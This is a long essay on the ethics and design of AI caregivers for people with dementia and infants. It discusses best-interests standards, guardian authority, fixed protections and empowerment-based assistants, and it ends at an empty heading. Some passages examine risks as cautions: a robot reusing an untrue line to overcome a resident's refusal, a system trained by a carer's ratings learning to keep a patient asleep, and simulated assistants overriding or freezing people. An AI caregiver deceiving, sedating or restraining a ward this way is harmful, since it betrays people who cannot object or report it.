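Dworkin assumed that people like Margo have only experiential interests, which Jaworska disputed in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). As Franklin-Hall summarises her account, a person values something if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and can say something about why it is good. She may also feel pride or shame about it. She does not need a view of her life as a whole, so a woman who has forgotten most of her past can still value being kind to the other residents.

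Jaworska also divided Dworkin's idea of autonomy into the ability to have convictions and the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, describes a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who once prized independence above everything. The patient has lost that commitment but still cares about her family, though her short-term memory is too poor for her to work out how to act on this. Jaworska concludes that the patient's present values should guide her care and that other people should help her carry them out. A machine could provide some of this support, for example by reminding her that her granddaughter is coming and helping her get ready.

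Respecting a person's current values can conflict with keeping them comfortable. Jaworska gives the example of a person with dementia who badly wants a new truck but does not see that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which he also cares about. Someone who respected his values might refuse him the truck and put up with his annoyance.

*The problem of value change* reports an objection from Jongsma and colleagues that people with dementia have passing wishes rather than values, because values develop over time and need reflection. The paper replies that this depends on a contestable definition of valuing. Jaworska later replaced valuing with a less demanding standard, caring, which requires only a sustained and coherent pattern of emotional attention to something. Carers could look for that pattern over several weeks, even in someone who can no longer give reasons.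 Once a person no longer cares about anything in this sense, Jaworska, unlike Dresser, would return to the person's former values.

### Infants and people who never had capacity

Infants have no former values that could guide their care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, best-interests judgments have traditionally been based on what a reasonable person would want, and have concentrated on general goods such as freedom from pain, comfort, and the development or recovery of physical and mental abilities. Attachment is also one of these goods. Hawkins observes that someone born with severe cognitive impairments may never understand a declaration of love but may still experience love through hugs and affectionate looks. A machine that kept an infant fed, warm and free of pain could therefore leave her worse off if it reduced the time her parents spent holding her.

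Once a person has a personality, carers should take it into account when judging what is good for her. A child or an adult with a mild intellectual disability may not be able to compare two treatments, but one treatment might stop her dancing or painting, or separate her from people she loves. Carers should give these effects a good deal of weight, but they do not have to treat them as decisive, because she may want something that would destroy other things she values and be unable to see the danger. With an infant or someone who has very severe brain damage, carers have little to go on except the general goods.

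These goods often conflict. Physiotherapy may hurt a child now but help her walk later, and neither an infant nor someone with advanced dementia can understand why a carer is hurting them.

### Adding up welfare over time

The simplest goal for a system on this view is to choose the action with the highest expected total of welfare:

total = w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + γ³w₃ + …

Here w₀ is the person's welfare this year, w₁ is her welfare next year, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each year's welfare counts compared with the previous year's. At γ = 1 every year counts equally, and at γ = 0 only the present year counts.

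Suppose that a painful therapy lowers an infant's welfare by 10 points this year and then raises it by 2 points in each of the next ten years. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on γ, the discount factor for future welfare.

| Weight on each later year (γ) | Cost this year | Weighted later benefit | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +20 | +10 | Give the therapy |
| 0.9 | −10 | +11.7 | +1.7 | Give the therapy |
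| 0.8 | −10 | +7.1 | −2.9 | Withhold it |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | Withhold it |

The answer changes at a γ of about 0.87, and it also depends on the therapy's chance of success. If the therapy worked only half the time, the total at γ = 1 would be zero. For a woman with advanced dementia who will probably live two more years, the total for the same therapy would be −6 even at γ = 1. A carer can therefore treat her differently from the infant without valuing her life any less.

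The same arithmetic applies to Dresser's chemotherapy example, from her remarks to the bioethics council. She supposed that chemotherapy would give a woman like Margo a 50% chance of living a year longer and an 80% chance of burdensome side effects. If V is the welfare in the extra year and C is the welfare lost to side effects, treatment is worthwhile only when 0.5V is greater than 0.8C, or V is more than 1.6 times C. Dresser thought chemotherapy was probably not in Margo's interest. Oral antibiotics for pneumonia would burden her much less and would probably work.

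An infant's behaviour contains no information about the right γ, so someone has to choose it. Hawkins describes the traditional view of prudence, on which people should care equally about all parts of their future. The philosopher Jeff McMahan instead thinks it is rational to care less about a future self to whom one has weaker psychological ties, such as shared memories and intentions. This discount helps Rupina because she has only weak ties to the woman who signed the directive, so that woman's wish to avoid dementia counts for little among Rupina's interests now, though McMahan himself thinks other considerations outweigh this. But an infant also has very weak ties to the ten-year-old she will become, so the same discount could justify withholding a therapy that would let her walk at ten, which most parents would reject. It seems better to keep γ close to 1 for infants and account for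 uncertainty about the future in the probabilities.

Counting every year equally also gives the system a reason to prolong a contented life and a reason not to prolong a miserable one. Hawkins stresses that many people with Alzheimer's disease are often frightened or anxious, and she does not claim that all of them are better off living longer. If a man had asked for every treatment but now spent his days in pain and terror, this view could support letting him die.

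### Wanting and liking

The calculation needs the person's welfare as an input, but an AI caregiver mostly observes what she reaches for and refuses. Reaching for something is evidence of *wanting*, the pull towards it. Welfare on this view depends more on *liking*, which is how good the thing feels when she has it. Kent Berridge's work showed that wanting and liking are separate systems in the brain.

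People with full capacity also want things that turn out not to satisfy them. Hawkins cites the tennis player John McEnroe, who wrote that he felt empty after reaching the top of his sport, which he had always wanted. She also mentions Beth, an accountant who is happy in her job but longs to be a writer, then tries it and finds that the life does not suit her. Both could report their disappointment and change course, whereas a resident with advanced dementia may reach for the same thing again the next day.

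Suppose a person keeps reaching for sweets but shows no pleasure in eating them. Inverse reinforcement learning would assign a high value to sweets. Suppose she also pushes the carer away at bath time but relaxes and hums once she is in warm water. The same method would assign a negative value to baths. In both cases the system should give more weight to her response during the activity than to the reach or push before it. This depends on the system being able to read her response, which is a separate problem.

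The distinction is dangerous if it is used to justify a machine ignoring refusals. A system that expected her to like the bath could force her into it every morning. Being forced is frightening, so the system has to count that fear as well as the pleasure of the warm water. Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, gives a further reason to respect the refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that controlling one's own experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy, and that it deserves protection in anyone who can still do it. On that account, her refusal matters even if the machine is right that she would like the bath. A carer could wait and offer the bath again later, or let her put a hand in the water first.

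### Using AI predictions to judge best interests

The preference predictors debated in the dispute over substituted judgment may be easier to defend here. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using them to support best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. They think a predictor could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster.

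Weissglass and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, the complaint that a predictor relies on impersonal information, in a stronger form than they find plausible. They answer that predictors could still be useful. That limited claim seems right. The best-interests standard has traditionally been based on what a reasonable person would want, so it already depends on generalisations about people, and data on thousands of patients may be a better basis for these than one tired doctor's impression. They also see best-interests decisions as a relatively uncontroversial setting for developers to test how well predictors work.

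But a predictor for Rupina should learn from data on people who have dementia, including how they respond to antibiotics, hospital wards and being moved. A survey of healthy adults shows what they would choose for an imagined illness, and Dresser's main complaint was that people choose badly for a life they have never lived. For infants, such a system could predict only outcomes such as pain and later ability.

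Doctors might also misuse the output. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that courts have ranked substituted judgment above best interests, and warns that a clinical team might therefore feel bound by a predicted preference. Doctors who meant to use a statistic as one piece of evidence about a woman's welfare could end up treating it as her own decision and overruling her family.

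### Contentment from sedation or illusion

If present experience governs, a machine might improve it in ways most people would find appalling. A heavily sedated resident shows no distress, so a system designed only to reduce distress would tend to keep her sedated. Counting all of her welfare, including her pleasures, usually avoids this, because sedation also deprives her of the taste of lunch and her daughter's visit. If her waking hours are mostly terror, sedation may still leave her better off overall and may be the right choice.

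The same difference matters for a proposal by Norman Cantor, which Byers (2020) describes in *Eudaimonia and well-being*. Cantor would let people arrange in advance for carers to stop giving them food and water once their dementia reached a chosen stage, with sedation to prevent pain. A system that counted only distress would have no reason to oppose this, but one that counted contentment would if the patient were happy, because she would lose all her remaining good months. Byers criticises Cantor and Dworkin for giving so little value to those months.

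A drug or device that made the resident blissful all day is harder to rule out. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives people any pleasures they like, and most people would not consider a life attached to it good. Hawkins can agree, because her principle requires good things to register with the person but does not imply that everything pleasant is good. She points to theories that require both that the person enjoy something and that the thing be good, such as Shelly Kagan's idea of well-being as enjoying the good. A system built on that idea would aim for enjoyment of real company or music, though its designers would have to decide which things are worth enjoying.

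Illusion raises a similar problem. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back while treating him kindly to his face. He feels fine, but most people think something bad is happening to him. Hawkins's principle can explain why, since he would be hurt if he knew. A resident might be comforted by a voice on a tablet that she takes for her dead sister's. If she could understand the truth and would be upset by it, the deception may already be bad for her. If her dementia is too advanced for her to understand the truth, she would not react to it, and the deception is not bad for her under the principle. People who still object need some other reason, perhaps a rule against deceiving patients that applies regardless of how the patients feel.

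### The life already lived

Franklin-Hall's main objection to Dresser concerns Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly happily in a care home. He walks around half undressed and has little privacy, and the staff do not intervene because he does not seem to mind. His children are upset because he used to think that being properly dressed and having privacy were essential to a dignified life, but if only his present experience counts, he has lost nothing.

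Franklin-Hall thinks the privacy Mr Amato used to value still counts among his interests, alongside whatever he cares about now. When a competent person drops a value, others can ask her why, and they should treat her new view as a revision of the old one. Mr Amato has not revised his view, because he can no longer understand or feel what privacy meant to him. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". This position also avoids an odd result in Jaworska's theory. Franklin-Hall imagines a Ms Bell, who used to want her heirlooms to stay in the family and now enjoys giving them away. On Jaworska's theory, her old wish stops mattering while she cares about other things and matters again once she cares about nothing.

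When a person's past and present selves conflict, Franklin-Hall would imagine her as she was just before her illness, watching her present self with sympathy and about to take that self's place, and ask what she would want. This is a reasonable exercise for a daughter who knew her mother well, but it would be hard to build into an AI caregiver, which would have to predict how a person's values would change after an experience she never had with her faculties intact. Some people with dementia also reject the idea that others should look after their past. Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes, "I am who I am now".

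In everyday care, the conflict between a person's former values and present experience is often small. Staff can probably keep Mr Amato dressed and close his door without spoiling his day, and his former values are a good reason to do so. If he fought them every time, the case for putting his present experience first would be much stronger. It is stronger still for Rupina, who would lose her life if her former values governed.

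## The view that guardians should direct the system

Somebody has to work out what Rupina's interests are and tell the doctors, whichever of those interests should come first. This is usually a relative, and many families would find it obvious that an AI caregiver should take instructions from the same person. The guardian would be the system's user, who instructs and rates it, and the ward would be its beneficiary.

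### Why guardians have authority

*Between Patient, Parent and Provider* (Salter, 2026) lists five reasons why parents normally decide for their children. They know the child, want things to go well for her, and know her point of view or can find it out. They also bear the responsibility for what they decide and are in the best position to balance her interests against those of the rest of the family. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) adds that families need some freedom from outside interference to flourish. Most of this is also true of a daughter who looks after her father.

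A relative can know what a person's particular gestures mean. In *It Feels Like My Spine is About to Break*, an Ethiopian mother explains that her daughter, who has cerebral palsy and hardly speaks, sticks out her tongue when she wants food. A feeding robot could easily classify that as a refusal. Paid carers miss signals too. A parent quoted in *Developing a theory of change to improve the implementation of communication support* describes a daughter who tapped on the settee when she needed the toilet. Some carers did not pick this up, so she got annoyed and stopped. A system installed after she stopped would have no taps to learn from, but her family could still tell it what they had meant.

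A guardian can also explain a decision to a doctor or a judge, and a court can take away the guardian's authority. The law gives parents wide powers. Salter quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who in *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) called parents' interest in the care and control of their children "perhaps the oldest" of the fundamental liberties that the US Supreme Court has recognised.

If an AI caregiver instead followed its own estimate of a child's best interests, its developer would acquire a power that US courts hesitate to give even to the state. Diekema points out that best interests depend on values. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child may believe that her salvation is at stake, and the best-interests standard does not settle whose idea of her good should prevail. With an AI caregiver, the developer's idea would probably prevail. This argument holds even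 if the software has more medical knowledge than the family.

The reasons for a guardian's authority may not all apply to the same person. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* examines them separately because they have different implications for how a surrogate should decide. An estranged son may have legal authority over his mother but know almost nothing about her present life, while a neighbour who visits every day knows a great deal but has no authority. A system could take facts about her from both of them, but instructions only from the son.

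### Acting through other people

*Relational autonomy* is the idea that people form and act on their values partly through their relationships with others. On this account, someone who can no longer act alone may still exercise some autonomy with other people's help. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, gives the relatives of a person with dementia three tasks: working out her wishes from what they know of her values and dislikes, acting on those wishes, and taking responsibility for justifying their decisions. A daughter who orders her mother's lunch could be helping her mother to act if she goes by her mother's tastes, but the decision is the daughter's alone if she orders whatever is quickest to clean up.

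*A Real Bucket of Worms*, which reports the views of people with dementia and their families, accepts that close relationships can support a person's autonomy. But it rejects the strong version of the theory, calling it a "legal fiction" that a supporter's decision counts as the person's own even when she cannot communicate any preference. A software system should therefore record the daughter's instruction under the daughter's name. If it stored the instruction as "resident's preference", it would hide who had made the decision, and might later treat the instruction as evidence of what the resident wanted.

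Kropf thinks robots could also support relational autonomy, for instance by alerting a nurse that someone needs the bathroom. The argument covers only early dementia, though, because people in the later stages usually cannot interact enough with such machines. Kropf also doubts that a robot can fully justify a decision, since any reason it displays comes from its program. For a resident with advanced dementia, then, relational autonomy better supports giving authority to her relatives than giving any to the machine.

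Carers may also help to sustain the ward as a person. In *Situated Personhood*, Brennan, Kelleher and colleagues (2023) reanalysed interviews with carers and observations of care for minimally communicative people, including some with advanced dementia or disorders of consciousness. The carers worked to "hold in personhood" these people by interpreting their cues and drawing on a shared history. Some also used technology such as biomusic, which turns signals from the body into sound. Brennan and colleagues conclude that people's personhood can fade and return as their circumstances and relationships change. They distinguish personhood from moral status, so a resident with no visitors may lose something important but is still owed moral consideration.

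*Supporting activity engagement by family carers at home* includes an account by Norman, whose wife tears up newspapers and folds the pieces again and again. He thinks she believes she is doing the housework. A cleaning robot would probably remove the scraps, but Norman would tell it to leave them alone and bring her another paper. Nobody can confirm his interpretation, but acting on it has little downside and keeps her occupied. A similar guess about whether she wanted to go on living would need much better support.

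Relatives and professionals often interpret the same patient differently. Edgar, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2014), in *Interpreting chronic disorders of consciousness*, analysed 51 interviews with people whose relatives were, or had been, in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. Medical specialists tended to rely on physical measurements, while families tended to rely on what made the patient unique and on their relationship with her. *A New Process Model for Relationship‐Centred Shared Decision‐Making in Physical Medicine* argues that without someone close to the patient, practitioners may miss her expressions or dismiss them as meaningless. A system that learned only from sensors would have the same weakness. Letting the guardian label what the sensors record would help, although a hopeful guardian may mistake a reflex for recognition.

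Shared history can also help a carer overcome a refusal. *Dementia and dignity of identity* describes a former teacher who would not let anyone brush his teeth until a carer told him that his students were waiting. The claim appealed to something he cared about, but it was untrue. If his guardian gave a talking robot this line, the robot could use it every time he refused.

### How far parents' authority goes

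Paediatric ethics has the most developed account of what guardians may decide. Lainie Friedman Ross's theory of *constrained parental autonomy* lets parents trade one child's best interests for the good of the family, as long as they meet every child's basic needs. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and they must provide what she needs to become an autonomous adult. *Pediatric Decision Making* (Quist, 2019) quotes Ross's argument that outsiders should not intervene when parents' decisions are "good enough", since people cannot agree on what is best.

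Diekema proposes a *harm threshold*, under which the state may overrule parents only if their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the alternatives. The state may not intervene merely because another choice would be better for the child. Diekema describes taking the children along on a drive for coffee and a video, which exposes them to a small risk for no benefit to them, yet nobody thinks the state should stop it.

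The harm threshold is only the first of Diekema's eight conditions for state intervention. The harm must also be imminent, and the refused treatment must be necessary, of proven efficacy and clearly better for the child than what the parents chose. There must be no less intrusive option. The state must treat similar cases alike, and most parents would have to agree that intervening was reasonable. Insulin for a diabetic child easily meets these conditions, but chemotherapy for Colin Newmark's Burkitt's lymphoma did not. Treatment offered him less than a 40% chance of survival, and without it he was certain to die. His parents' refusal clearly put him at risk of serious harm, but the Delaware Supreme Court let it stand because the treatment was itself so toxic and dangerous.

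Lynn Gillam's *zone of parental discretion* covers parents' decisions that are not the best for their child but are not harmful either. Doctors first ask whether the parents' decision would probably cause the child significant harm. If it would, they ask whether overriding the parents would harm her more. *Hearing Parents’ Voices* applies this test to Deaf parents who refuse a cochlear implant for their deaf child. It concludes that doctors should respect the refusal, because forced surgery could damage the child's relationship with her parents and the implant may fail if they cannot commit to the process. Someone who worried more about the child's later education and employment could follow the same two steps and reach the opposite conclusion.

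These accounts have much in common, and Diekema (2024) argues in *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* that such principles converge. But they are hard to turn into software because they don't define "significant" or "serious". In *Settling for second best*, Nair, Savulescu and colleagues (2017) applied five ethical frameworks to the case of a premature baby whose parents objected on religious grounds to a lung medicine made from pigs and wanted a substitute. A strict best-interests standard ruled out a less effective substitute, and the other four frameworks gave no clear answer.

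Nair and colleagues also surveyed 178 people in the United States. A majority would let parents choose a treatment that raised the baby's risk of death by four percentage points. Partly because of this, they suggest tolerating parental choices that carry less than a 5% risk of serious harm, less than 15% for medium harm such as an extra operation, and less than 50% for small harms. They offer these figures as a starting point for debate, but the 5% limit seems too high. At that threshold, doctors would prevent one death for every 20 or fewer families they overruled. The respondents were also inconsistent, because they were more willing to let parents refuse treatment, with a 30% risk of death, than choose a substitute with a 29% risk.

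Guardians of adults should have less discretion than parents. Salter cites an argument that parents are not surrogates, because their position is morally unique. A mother may bring up her daughter in her own religion, but if the mother later has dementia, the daughter has no similar right over her and is supposed to follow her mother's wishes or interests. Ross's theory is also of little help here, since it defines a child's needs partly by the autonomous adult she will become. A woman with advanced dementia will not become one, and neither will some children with severe intellectual disabilities. The harm threshold can protect them too, but even when a decision is not harmful enough to cross it, their guardians still have to justify it by the ward's own values and enjoyments.

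### The guardian as user

In training, the guardian would compare recordings of two meals and choose the better one, and a reward model would learn from the answers. The question should be about the ward ("Which meal went better for her?"), because "Which do you prefer?" also invites the guardian to reward a quick meal with no mess. In everyday use, the guardian would give instructions and explain the ward's signals, such as the protruding tongue. Nurses could add observations, but because they are not guardians, their ratings should not outweigh the daughter's without anyone noticing.

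No standard rules exist for how such a system should respond to instructions. The accounts of parental authority suggest something like this for a feeding robot:

| What the guardian asks for | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something that depends on the family's values or the ward's habits | Halal food, lunch at two, her favourite songs | Follow the instruction |
| Something worse for the ward than an available alternative, but without serious risk | A shorter wait between spoonfuls, although she turns away more often | Show the guardian the record, suggest a longer wait, and accept the answer |
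| Something that conflicts with the ward's recorded wishes | Meat for a lifelong vegetarian | Ask for a reason and save it for the next review of her care |
| Something that puts the ward at significant risk of serious harm | Thin drinks after she has repeatedly choked on them | Stop giving them and call a nurse or doctor |

A system can question a guardian's instruction without overruling it. In Salter's framework, clinicians begin by recommending what is best for the child's health, while parents may also consider the family's other obligations. In Salter's example, the parents of Jaylen, a nine-year-old with Crohn's disease, prefer an unproven diet to the drug his doctor recommends. The doctor fears the disease will get worse, but Jaylen is in no immediate danger. A system in his home could help with the diet, chart his weight and symptoms for everyone to see, and remind his parents when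 to see the doctor again. Jaylen can say that his stomach problems make it hard to play football, and Salter thinks a child's perspective should carry some weight as evidence. Because a ward who cannot give feedback cannot report such problems, the system should at least show the guardian every sign of distress it detects, including those that reflect badly on its own performance.

Asking guardians for their reasons is more controversial. Diekema holds that only the likely outcome should determine whether the state intervenes, while *Do Reasons Matter?* (2024) argues that parents' reasons matter ethically in several ways. Whoever is right, there is a practical case for a care system to ask. Diekema mentions parents who refuse pain medication for a child with cancer because they fear it will kill him. If they gave that reason, a nurse could discuss the drug's safety with them, which might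 resolve the dispute.

A system also has to consider risk over time. Nair and colleagues' thresholds apply to single decisions about treatment, but a feeding robot repeats the same action three times a day. If each meal carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious choking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such episode in a year would be

1 − 0.999^1,095 ≈ 67%

A robot that compared each meal's risk separately with a 5% threshold would never raise the alarm. The robot should instead add up the risk over the weeks or months the instruction will probably remain in place.

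When the system raises an alarm, it should normally contact a person who can examine the ward, because many alarms will be false. Suppose 10 guardians in 1,000 give dangerous instructions, and the software detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. About 50 of its 59 alarms would be mistaken. Reporting all these families to the authorities would do a lot of damage. Quist warns that even a simple challenge from professionals can weaken the trust between a child and her parents. In *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making*, Ross says that clinicians should involve the state only as a last resort and can ask for an ethics consultation first. An AI caregiver could follow the same order, except in an emergency. The guardian should know in advance who receives the alarms but should not be able to remove the last outside contact. If the dangerous instruction is to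 stop feeding the ward, refusing to carry it out helps only if someone comes to feed her.

### The two premises

This view assumes that guardians know what is good for the ward and that they want it. A simple way to picture a guardian's rating is:

rating = ward's welfare + error of judgment + guardian's own interests

The system can learn to serve the ward if the last two terms are small. More ratings will average out random errors, but a father who always mistakes his daughter's grimace for a smile will teach the system to make her grimace. Likewise, if an exhausted wife gives higher ratings when her husband sleeps through the afternoon, the system will learn to keep him asleep.

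The two kinds of failure need different remedies. The father might change his ratings if a nurse showed him what a grimace of pain looks like. The wife may already know that her husband would rather be awake, so better information about him would not help. She may need someone to take over for a few afternoons a week, and someone besides her needs to be able to see how much he sleeps.

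## The view that fixed protections should come before estimates of what the ward wants

Some people would give an AI caregiver a short list of protections that hold whatever anyone thinks the ward wants. Such a rule could have protected the husband whose exhausted wife taught a system to keep him asleep. If the software had no way to keep a patient asleep for someone else's convenience, her ratings could not have trained it to. Good nurses already work like this when they treat a new patient's pain without first needing to know his opinions.

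### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role instead of trying to match someone's preferences. People's preferences change as they learn, adapt to what is available and are influenced by others, so it is often unclear which ones a system should satisfy. They also think developers misdescribe RLHF, because a rater who picks the more helpful or less harmful of two answers is applying a standard rather than reporting what she wants for herself. Similarly, a nurse who watches recordings of two meals can judge which was safer and gentler without knowing what the resident would have chosen.

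Their main example is a general-purpose assistant, which should admit uncertainty about what its user wants and help her make hard choices without making them for her. This assumes that the user can choose. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) offers a better starting point for infants. It defines care as meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment, and a need as anything necessary for at least a minimal level of well-being. A carer can see that a baby needs food and warmth without a theory of what she prefers.

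They also point out that the company behind the machine can change or withdraw it. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, were very upset when an update changed its behaviour. A ward cannot look for another carer, so one standard should be that her care does not stop because someone missed a payment.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to help set its standards by agreement. Wards cannot take part, but people in the early stages of dementia and patients who have regained the ability to communicate can.

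### Open futures and basic capabilities

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old cannot yet use her right to walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated it. Adults should therefore avoid closing off important choices before a child can make them. A carer can apply this without predicting what an infant will want at 20, because the child will need to walk, communicate and trust people for almost anything she might want.

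Nobody can keep every option open, though. Parents who raise a child in one language and one religion narrow her future, and most people do not object. Feinberg's argument is most useful against large and permanent losses. It is also of little use for a woman with advanced dementia, who will not regain the ability to choose.

The *capabilities approach* also covers her. The economist Amartya Sen began this theory and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it. It judges justice by what people are really able to do and be. Nussbaum argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. However, *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) notes that it is unclear where the minimum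 lies.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the idea into a test for AI systems. A system must leave a person at least one way of living in which she reaches the minimum for every capability. A surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another, so a robot could not justify leaving a resident alone all day by feeding her perfectly. Judging her best interests, by contrast, would usually involve weighing food against company.

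London and Heidari limit their model to competent adults. They base the entitlement on people's interest in forming and pursuing a plan for their lives, which someone with advanced dementia can no longer do. Nussbaum's appeal to human dignity extends to wards more easily. The test also needs changes. London and Heidari let the minimum vary with a person's characteristics, so it does not demand what a profound disability rules out. For someone already below the minimum, they require at least that the system not reduce her capabilities further, but a resident in untreated pain needs more. A competent adult may decline an opportunity to eat, but an infant cannot take one up by herself, so her carer has to feed her.

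### What the protections would contain

A reasonable list for an AI caregiver would include at least these:

- Relieve pain. If the ward shows signs of pain, the system stops anything that may be causing it and calls someone who can treat it.
- Avoid restraint. Straps, locked doors and sedatives given for the staff's convenience all count, and so does a tray she cannot push away. If restraint is unavoidable, it should be as light and brief as possible.
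- Preserve human contact. The machine should not replace the time people spend holding the ward, talking to her or eating with her.
- Prefer actions that someone can undo. This does not always mean waiting, since an untreated infection can kill.
- Call a person. The system does this when it detects danger, when it cannot interpret what it observes, and when the other protections conflict. The person has to be able to come.

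Developers could treat a breach as a cost, but then a large enough expected benefit would outweigh it. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) gives a stricter rule:

a*(s) = the action a with the highest value v(s, a), among the actions permitted in situation s

Under this rule, the system uses its estimate of the ward's wishes only to choose among permitted actions. For example, a robot would not be allowed to hold a resident down in a bath, even if it estimated a 95% chance that she would enjoy the bath.

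The rule gives no answer when every action would breach a protection. A dying man may need so much morphine that he can no longer respond to his family, and he may die before it wears off. Relieving his pain then conflicts with the protections for human contact and reversibility. Designers have to rank the protections in advance, and in this case pain relief should probably come first.

### Assistance by empowerment

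Engineers have a related idea, which is to make a person's ability to affect the world part of the machine's goal. They call this ability *empowerment*. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant could increase it instead of trying to infer what the person wants. The standard definition is:

empowerment in state s = max over p(A | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions the person could take, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I is the *mutual information* between A and S′, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to the action sequences. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach.

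Suppose a laundry trolley blocks a man in a powered wheelchair, so that he can reach only his bed or the bathroom. His empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a robot moves the trolley and he can then reach eight places, his empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot does not need to know whether he wants to go to the window or the television. Opening a second door into the same room would not increase his empowerment, and unreliable controls would reduce it. If he had two destinations and the chair took him to the wrong one 10% of the time, he would have about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

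Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare such an assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make her own choices instead of deciding how her life should turn out. This is close to Feinberg's idea of an open future.

### What the experiments found

Du and colleagues first tested assistants on a simulated person trapped on a grid by four blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant could not see the person's goal. When it tried to infer the goal and any square was a candidate, the person reached the goal in 50% of trials. Sometimes the assistant pushed a block onto the goal by mistake. The person then stopped beside the block and gave no further clues, so the assistant never corrected the error. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded in every trial. It took 4.8 steps on average, compared with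 2.57 for goal inference when there were only two candidate goals, including the right one.

Next, 20 people played a difficult spacecraft-landing game in which software shared the controls. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the software's training included a bonus for empowerment, and 17% without it. True empowerment was too slow to compute, so the bonus rewarded states from which random actions led to widely spread positions. If the bonus was too large, the software tended to override the player and hover, and sometimes prevented landing.

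Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings. They measured *effective empowerment*, which depends on how the person actually behaves rather than on the best possible choice of actions. In one layout of the cooking game *Overcooked*, their assistant scored 91.3 with a simulated human partner, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that acted randomly and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. They also proved that greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward, but the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes and that people could eventually reach any state. Neither assumption holds for a resident who wants a few familiar things and cannot walk.

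*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant that learned to fill in predictable code and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. A care robot could similarly fasten a resident's buttons after she has picked a cardigan. But the programmers knew what they were trying to write and could reject a bad suggestion.

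A ward also often shares a room with the person who instructs the machine. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help a user and measured the effect on a bystander, compared with an assistant that acted randomly. They tested four types of assistant, each in its own set of 100 layouts. Depending on the type, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred the user's goal. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. If the guardian is the user and the ward is the bystander, freezing is a form of restraint, which a fixed rule would prohibit.

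Yang and colleagues also tried a goal that adds the user's and bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new goal increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less under this goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose giving extra weight to people with little power. If the weight is high enough, even large gains for several others cannot make up for one person losing her last bit of choice. This would suit a ward whose only remaining choice is whether to open her mouth, but the work is theoretical so far.

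### When more options do not help

Suppose opening a stairwell door raises the number of places a resident can reach from eight to 16, or from 3 bits to 4. Each day with the door open also brings a 1% chance of a fall that leaves her with 1 bit from then on. Over ten days, her expected daily bits add up to about 38 with the door open and 30 with it locked. Over 100 days, the totals are about 288 and 300. A system that planned only a short way ahead would therefore open the door. Even a system that planned further ahead would count only her lost mobility, not the pain of a broken hip. Keeping the door locked is a restraint, so the best response may be to call someone to walk downstairs with her.

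Many wards also cannot use the options they have. Heitzig and Potham account for this with β, the same measure of reliability as in inverse reinforcement learning. In a simple model with their preferred settings, the best number of options to offer is about e^β − 1, which is about six when β is 2 and one or two when β is 1. When β is close to zero, the machine should offer one option, which means choosing for the ward. This may be sensible when the choice is what to have for lunch, but it leaves very little choice for the method to protect. Effective empowerment has a similar problem. If a woman always lies still, her effective empowerment is zero whatever the robot does, so the robot has no reason to turn her over or bring her a blanket.

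For a dying patient, keeping options open can be the wrong aim. A system designed only to maximize empowerment might withhold morphine because it makes him drowsy. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example of a couple whose choice of holidays shrinks when they have a child. No assistant should discourage them from having one for that reason. Empowerment is more useful for choosing among actions that already meet the fixed protections, for example in deciding which of two safe routes to clear for a wheelchair.

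### When a fixed rule is wrong for the person

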